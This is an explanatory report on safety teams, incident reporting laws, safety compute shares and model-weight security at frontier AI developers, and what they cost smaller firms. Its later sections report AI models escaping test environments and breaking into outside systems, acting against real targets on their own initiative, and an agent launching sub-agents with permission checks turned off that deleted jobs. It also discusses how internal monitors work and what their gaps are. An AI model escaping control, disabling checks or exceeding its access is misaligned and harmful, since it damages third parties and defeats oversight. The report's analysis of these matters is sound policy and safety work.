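# Safety teams, incident sharing and risk reporting at frontier AI developers, and what they cost smaller ones

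## The safeguards and the companies they are meant for

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 these companies and a handful of governments have settled on three organisational safeguards for the most capable models: developers employ dedicated safety and security teams, share what they learn about risks with competitors and government, and commit to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results. These safeguards concern people and information rather than the design of the models, which probably made them easier to agree on. They also cost money, and the main dispute is whether smaller companies and universities can afford them.

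### The models and the harms in view

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and that others can use to build many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Training one means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who copies them can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards without help from the company that trained it.

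California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, gives one of the more exact descriptions of the harms in question (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, job losses or everyday errors, or information that anyone could find in much the same form without a foundation model.

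European regulators work from a similar list. Kodama and Chen (2026) compare the two in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff. Both lists cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the European one also includes harmful manipulation.

Most of these risks were still forecasts when companies made their first promises in 2023, but some have since been observed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points to models that have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. These computer intrusions are poor evidence either way about biological weapons.

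### Why teams, channels and published tests

Signs of a dangerous capability often appear first inside the company, before release, and someone has to look for them. Engineers whose job is to ship a product have little time to look and some reason not to find anything. This is why developers have safety teams, whose main job is to find and reduce the harm their models could do. A security team protects the weights, the code and the test environments from theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. The threats include outsiders, disloyal employees and, more recently, the models themselves. Kodama and Chen note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI counts a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat.

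Without a channel for sharing incidents, problems that one company's staff discover stay inside that company. Other developers need this information because their models share weaknesses, and a trick that gets past one model's refusals may well work on another's. Governments need it too, because they cannot warn a hospital or a power company about an attack they have not heard of.

The commitment to test and report is meant to give outsiders evidence about a model's safety. They have little reason to accept a developer's assurance that a model is safe without some account of the tests behind it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which policy draws on the industry's expertise while third-party evaluators, whistleblowers and public disclosure let everyone else check the industry's claims. Outside auditors have begun to examine whether companies have kept such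 commitments.

Incident sharing and risk reporting depend on the safety team more than it depends on them. If the team does not look for a capability, the developer has nothing to share or publish about it, and an outside reader of the developer's report may not realise that anything is missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research, rates the evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management practices as limited, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to measure it.

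### From promises to law

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary commitments. The fact sheet, in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), already contains most of the later agenda. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information on managing risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The fact sheet included no penalties for companies that broke these promises.

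Later that year some companies began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies setting out which risks a developer tests for, which results trigger action and what that action is. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The signatories also agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. That last phrase is the closest the text comes to requiring a safety team, and the text does not specify a headcount or a budget.

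Cohere and Mistral AI, both far smaller than Google or Microsoft, signed the same Seoul commitments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies joined later. At least twelve companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

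Legislation came next. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that it would have required annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped both requirements. Those it kept were close to what the leading companies had already promised. This seems to be the general pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the more ambitious state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

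The change was still substantial, because it made a promise enforceable. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York, Illinois and the European Union have comparable rules, at different stages.

| Law | What the leading developers must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
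| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with registration and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Signed, but not in force until 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Not in force until the start of 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

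The details for Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press account of the state laws. Europe's Code of Practice is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Meta has not signed and must show compliance by other means. Enforcement is recent. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety and security. The American position is less settled. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes a presidential order of December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI at all.

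### Who counts as a frontier developer

A developer's obligations under California's SB 53 depend on two definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The count includes the original training run and any later training of the same model. A *large* frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

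Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer may include this report in its system card, the longer document that companies commonly publish alongside a model. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

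In California, a well-funded start-up with few customers has the lighter set of duties if it trains a model above the computing threshold, while a company with billions in revenue has no duties under these provisions if all its models stay below it. New York's legislature adopted the same computing and revenue thresholds in its March 2026 amendments, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The European computing threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and Kodama and Chen mention no revenue test, only a possible waiver from the AI Office. A small company whose model falls between the two computing thresholds can therefore be exempt in California but covered in the EU.

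### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title by timing, direction and purpose. People often treat them as one activity. The brief comes from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Information sharing among developers, researchers and governments is continuous and mostly voluntary. It takes place before anything has gone wrong, to help them learn and prevent incidents. Incident reporting begins only after a defined event. Information then goes one way, from the developer to an authority, usually because a law requires it, so that the authority knows what happened and can oversee the industry. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it in real time. It happens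 mostly inside the affected company, and whom the company contacts depends on the case.

Suppose a developer's staff discover a way of phrasing questions that gets a model to give detailed help with a pathogen, and nobody has used it yet. Warning other developers is information sharing. The discovery itself is a near miss, which may not meet any legal definition of an incident. If somebody uses the method and people are hurt, the developer has to notify the state, within a deadline that varies from law to law. Incident response includes blocking the accounts involved, closing the gap and finding out what else the attacker obtained, and it can't wait until the notification is filed.

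If taking part in a sharing group could itself trigger a duty to report, companies would share less, and early warnings would be the first to stop. A legal duty to report also doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond. The Frontier Model Forum also wants reportable incidents defined narrowly, so that serious reports don't get lost among trivial ones. That worry is reasonable, but the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so a narrow definition would suit them anyway.

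### The objection from cost

A common objection to these safeguards is that they require money and specialists that smaller developers and universities do not have. Much of the cost is about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose that five specialists cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and 20 per cent for one that brings in $10 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that start-ups with limited resources should not carry the same regulatory burdens as rich platforms, and that many of the exemptions on offer fail to spare them. The firm has a stake in the matter because it invests in such start-ups, but that does not make the arithmetic wrong.

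The findings in California's SB 53 include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Another finding is that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. A model's capabilities do not depend on its developer's revenue. An exemption spares a small company the framework and the filings, but the company still needs people who know what to do if its model weights are stolen. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident response as resource-intensive and best prepared in advance by designated teams.

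Few if any universities train models on the scale these laws cover, and New York's law exempts qualifying academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Universities more often have difficulty getting information about risks. Under the White House commitments, companies would share what they knew about risks with academics, among others. But the sharing agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 began as a pilot among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and included no universities or small developers.

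## Setting up a safety team and giving it authority

A company that sets up a safety team has to decide what the team works on, how many people and how much computing power it gets, whom it reports to, and whether it can stop a test, a training run or a release. The laws and voluntary commitments leave most of these decisions to the company.

### What the team covers

Safety work at a frontier developer usually has three parts. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon. Misuse monitoring looks for and blocks harmful activity once a model is running. These parts require people with different skills. Alignment researchers run experiments on models, testers need some knowledge of pathogens or hacking, and monitoring staff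 do work similar to that of a bank's fraud department. A separate team normally handles security.

A safety team that monitors only customers will miss what models do inside the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI has since widened its internal monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated classifiers inspect a model's activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

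### How many people

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist tried to count the industry's safety staff (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent.

It is hard to tell whom Olson counted. She calls her figure a rough estimate, and according to Mentat she did not disclose her method or define a safety role, although alignment research, policy work and the moderation of harmful content are different jobs. Team sizes also vary widely around the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's at about 200 people and xAI's at two or three, which would leave roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

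An earlier count of the whole field gave far lower figures for the same companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical total includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had 50.

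The two counts for OpenAI, 15 and about 200, were made less than 15 months apart. Growth can't explain much of the gap, since the forum post finds the technical safety field growing by 21 per cent a year. Most of the gap probably comes from the definition of who counts as safety staff. The post's author counted people who worked full-time on technical safety research or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He or she used team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and described the final numbers as intuitive guesses. Readers thought them too low. One put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40, and another inferred from past revisions that the true total might be 50 per cent higher, or even double.

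Total staff numbers are also changing quickly. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), and Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) put Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000 in June. If OpenAI's safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall to 2.5 per cent. Neither page is a strong source, but the 3.4 per cent figure is certainly out of date. Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of effort. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*.

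### How much computing power

Safety researchers who cannot get time on the company's chips cannot train or test a large model, so a team's share of computing power may matter more than its size. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received anything close to the promised share.

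Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise or check whether the company was keeping it. The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, a fifth of the original amount is only 1.25 per cent of the total two years later.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 per cent. Soni reports that Anthropic called these figures conservative, because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. The safety share of all the computing Anthropic runs is smaller, since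 the figures cover only research. Anthropic's draft share prospectus did not disclose what it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Neither number shows what the share should be, which Gan (2026) treats as an economic problem in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one laboratory during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. In the model, a regulator divides the laboratory's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan starts from an assumed reference split of 50, 5 and 45 per cent, under which the period lasts 18 months. That split doesn't fit Anthropic's accounts well, because paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of its computing spending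 in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The risk of it in any month is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk of spending a month at a given level of capability, v is the speed at which capability rises, k is the risk that comes with each step up, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up λ over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). More knowledge reduces every later risk, so safety research is worth more the earlier it is done.

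In Gan's model, both kinds of research have diminishing returns. The pace of capability research grows with the square root of its computing power, so halving its share cuts the pace to about 71 per cent of what it was. The laboratory then finishes only 4.1 months late, because its stock of chips keeps growing. For safety, Gan assumes that half of the learning at the reference share needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

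The regulator then looks for the split with the lowest risk, subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

| How the laboratory divides its computing power | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
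|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up more at first, then nothing | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Capability research gives up a constant share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The last row shows the best constant split if customers could not use any of the chips that capability research frees at the end of the period. Finishing late would then do customers little harm, so it is better to take the chips for extra safety research from capability research. If customers could use all the freed chips at once, a delay would hurt them much more, and Gan finds that the chips should come from the customers' share instead. The two options are equally good when the customers' share after the period ends is 63.5 per cent.

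That answer depends heavily on the assumed split. If capability research already takes more than 64 per cent of computing power, cutting it is cheaper no matter how much customers can use. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes from those accounts that the laboratory should slow its capability work. But the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent. The answer can also reverse if customers value extra computing power differently than assumed, or if extra computing power affects research speed more or less than assumed.

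The probabilities in the table are less well supported than the ranking. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead, the best plan paid for by customers lowers it to 14 per cent. The productivity of safety research matters more. Gan chose a value for it to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, raising its share to 14.5 per cent lowers the risk from 97.9 to 96.8 per cent, a reduction of about one percentage point, compared with 17 in the baseline. The model can help a regulator decide who should pay for effective safety research, but it provides no evidence that the research is effective.

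Gan also assumes the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its chips and can enforce the split, which nobody could do for the Superalignment promise. Even with full access to the records, an inspector would have to decide which experiments count as safety research, and some experiments make models both safer and more capable.

### Whom the team reports to, and what it can stop

A head of safety who reports to the head of product must ask permission from the person whose launch date is at stake. Most large developers now promise some supervision from higher up. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which Gan describes, six AI and chip companies committed to having internal teams make sure the controls work, independent auditors assess those controls, and a board committee oversee the results. The accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

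Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual arrangement in which a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. If he is right, a safety team that lost an argument with the founders would have no guaranteed way to appeal.

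Authority to stop work is easier to judge when a company has written it down. The Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky binds the company but does not give any team a veto. OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026 are more specific. Help Net Security reports that an alert pointing to a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which OpenAI's more capable models use software tools.

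This rule is strong because its default lets staff interrupt an expensive experiment without first proving that the model is dangerous. But it applies to training and testing, and does not give the safety team power over product releases, where commercial pressure is greatest. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive.

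### What became of the teams

Safety teams did not steadily decline after the Superalignment team ended. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists an alignment and safety group at Meta, founded in 2025, with an estimated five people. But in 2026 there was a series of departures and one disputed closure.

*One week in AI safety* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". An OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. In September another Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Resignations deprive a safety team of people who knew the models well and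 were willing to object, but they are weak evidence that the remaining work got worse, because people leave companies for many reasons.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that responsibility moved to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

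Neither side disputes that separate people are now responsible for separate risks, but they disagree about whether a group of specialists under a common head is still a team. The change also came amid other departures. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam among those who had recently left.

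### Whether the teams make AI safer

Most of the available evidence shows that safety teams are busy. Companies publish safety papers, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure their share of each company's research. Its author warns that this number's connection to what really matters is dubious. Anthropic screens every action its research agents take, and Soni reports that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. That is over 21,000 in a month, but the figure doesn't show how many would have done any damage.

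A safety team can also produce a long document that fails to support its conclusion. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of AI-run research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems including its sample size and how its questions were framed.

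There is less evidence that safety teams have an effect. The evidence is of faults that a company fixed and work that it delayed or stopped to its own disadvantage. According to an account carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic found that it had used models without the required safeguards for biological risks. It fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The repair was real, though the fault was in the company's own safety process. Anthropic also halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, as the newsletter The Signal reports, and delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026).

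OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the most substantial case. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its safety framework, and that it was pausing some work. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured and tested its research environments. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to frontier research.

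The slowdown shows that a test result can change what a company does, even when the change is expensive. It is less clear how much credit the safety team deserves. OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown. One was that its models had already broken into another company's systems, an embarrassing incident that might have forced a pause even at a company with no safety team. The other reason, the evidence about Astra, is a stronger argument for having a safety team, because somebody had to assess the model against a threshold before its release. Nobody has compared similar developers with and without such teams, and a delay does not by itself prove that it prevented harm.

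The timing is also relevant to the argument that companies can spread safety work through the teams that build the models. Specialists who sit with the engineers may notice a problem while the design is still easy to change, whereas a separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI made this very costly safety decision within weeks of breaking up its central team. That counts in favour of spreading the work out, but a few weeks is too short a trial because the old team's staff and procedures were still in place.

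Constantin says the drawback is that no single team has the whole picture. A model that escapes from a test environment is both a cybersecurity problem and an alignment problem, so specialists in the two fields might each leave it to the other. When safety staff are spread across product teams, outsiders also find them harder to count, and a manager with a deadline can more easily move them to other work. A common head of safety outside the product teams, which OpenAI says it has, solves some of these problems, provided the head can stop work that a product manager wants to continue.

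## Building a security team for model weights and test environments

The security team's main task is to prevent theft of the model weights, because a safety team has no control over a stolen model. The security team must also protect training data and the closed systems in which the developer tests models before release.

### What the team guards, and against whom

The weights of a large model are files that run to several terabytes. Copying them takes time, so a developer that caps how fast data can leave its network has longer to notice a theft. The techniques that make AI systems better are harder to contain, because they are scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some can be explained in a short conversation. Access controls cannot remove what a researcher remembers after leaving for a competitor. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the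 American research organisation RAND, counts 44 routes by which such techniques could leak.

An intruder might also alter a model instead of copying it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its past safety targets, describes a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing its internal model traffic and found one harmless fault as a result.

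The security team has to keep intruders out of test environments and prevent the models being tested from getting out. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so a test environment may hold the developer's newest model in its least restrained form.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's safety framework at the time, has one of the clearer lists of human adversaries. The list is part of the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, which covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make, for example, biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to protect these models' weights from criminals, terrorists, political hackers, corporate spies, its own employees, and states that attack widely without picking a target. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten private groups with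 a state's resources.

The standard also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It therefore leaves out the employees who can most easily reach the weights. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the main danger at this level of capability is many people getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's refusals than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights anyway. But one employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone an unguarded model.

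### From access controls to hired attackers

The work starts with reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes ten controls, including a requirement that a second employee approve requests for access. Staff log in with a physical security key from a company-managed device, and holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Most researchers need to run a model but don't need a copy of it, so well-designed tools can let them work without access to the weights.

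Some people will still need access, and an insider-threat programme is meant to reduce the risk they pose. Anthropic's policy web page (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 for clearance levels, permissions tailored to each role, and barriers between types of asset, so that one disloyal employee can reach only part of what the company holds. The company also planned to teach staff about insider risk and encourage them to report it. Screening applicants is harder because a private employer can't see what an intelligence service knows about them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes vetting for sensitive AI work among the jobs that companies and government should do together.

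Contractors are insiders too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out through an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks.

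Isolation also has to cover test systems run by other companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, being tested without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems. They reached the internet through a third party's misconfigured test environment. As with OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face the same summer, isolation failed when the models were least restrained. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests and ran one cyber challenge 122 times. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on its own initiative.

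The team also has to log activity and have somebody read the logs. In February 2026 Anthropic's automated supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week in employees' use of its coding tool. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. The supervisor had caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

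A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report said the company sampled 0.2 per cent of one large class of internal traffic, and the cyber incidents that led it to raise its risk rating all happened there. If a model misbehaves in 100 exchanges and a monitor samples traffic at random at that rate, the chance of catching even one of the 100 in the sample is about 18 per cent. In another case, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

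The developer also pays outsiders to attack its defences, a practice known as red-teaming. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for independent testers with a reputation in the industry and a record in competitions. In early 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Anthropic's plans also include decoys such as fake model weights. An honest employee has little reason to open one, so an alarm from a decoy is usually worth investigating.

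### RAND's five levels

The usual standard for this kind of security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct routes of attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. From this analysis, RAND derived five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

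| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The top level is very demanding. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

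The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out that laboratories do not publish their security levels. Their safety frameworks help only a little. METR finds that weight security is common in twelve companies' policies, but the promises tend to be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also scored twelve frameworks, comparing them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 21 per cent on measures to reduce risk, which include protection against theft and against models copying themselves out. The score covers written commitments, so a company's actual defences could be better or worse.

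Anthropic has been more open than most. Its ASL-3 standard seems roughly equivalent to SL3 against outsiders, but falls short of SL3 against insiders with access to the weights. In February 2026 the company wrote that stopping those insiders, or states with new methods of attack, would take investment beyond what it had "currently achieved". According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report adds that no frontier developer meets that bar. That includes Anthropic, but its claim about competitors is an informed opinion because it can't inspect their systems.

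Anthropic thinks that more capable models will need more protection. Version 3.4 of its policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level on its own. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible, in its May 2026 safety roadmap, that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for general hardening of internal systems is later, on 1 July 2027.

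### Five to ten per cent of staff

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". The policy does not define "security-adjacent", so the figure could include engineers who maintain access systems as well as full-time security specialists.

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer contains the figure. In it, Anthropic says it came to find specific lists of controls too rigid for defining future levels of protection, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The percentage is therefore best read as one company's estimate from May 2025. Anthropic has not since confirmed it or explained why it was wrong.

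| Employees | Security staff at 5% | Security staff at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 150 | 300 |
| 300 | 15 | 30 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 3 |

A percentage works poorly for a small company because much of the security work does not shrink with headcount. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, before holidays and sickness. The company of 30 can't staff that watch even if its security employees do nothing else, while the company of 300 can do so and still have people left to run access controls and review suppliers.

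Two or three people can do a fair amount of the remaining work, including issuing security keys, restricting which devices connect, requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights, and keeping the test network separate from the office network. A small company also has less to defend. In a company of 30, perhaps four people need to work with the weights, and everyone knows who they are. If an automated system picks out the 20 transcripts a week that most need review, one person can read them, but somebody first has to build the system and then maintain it.

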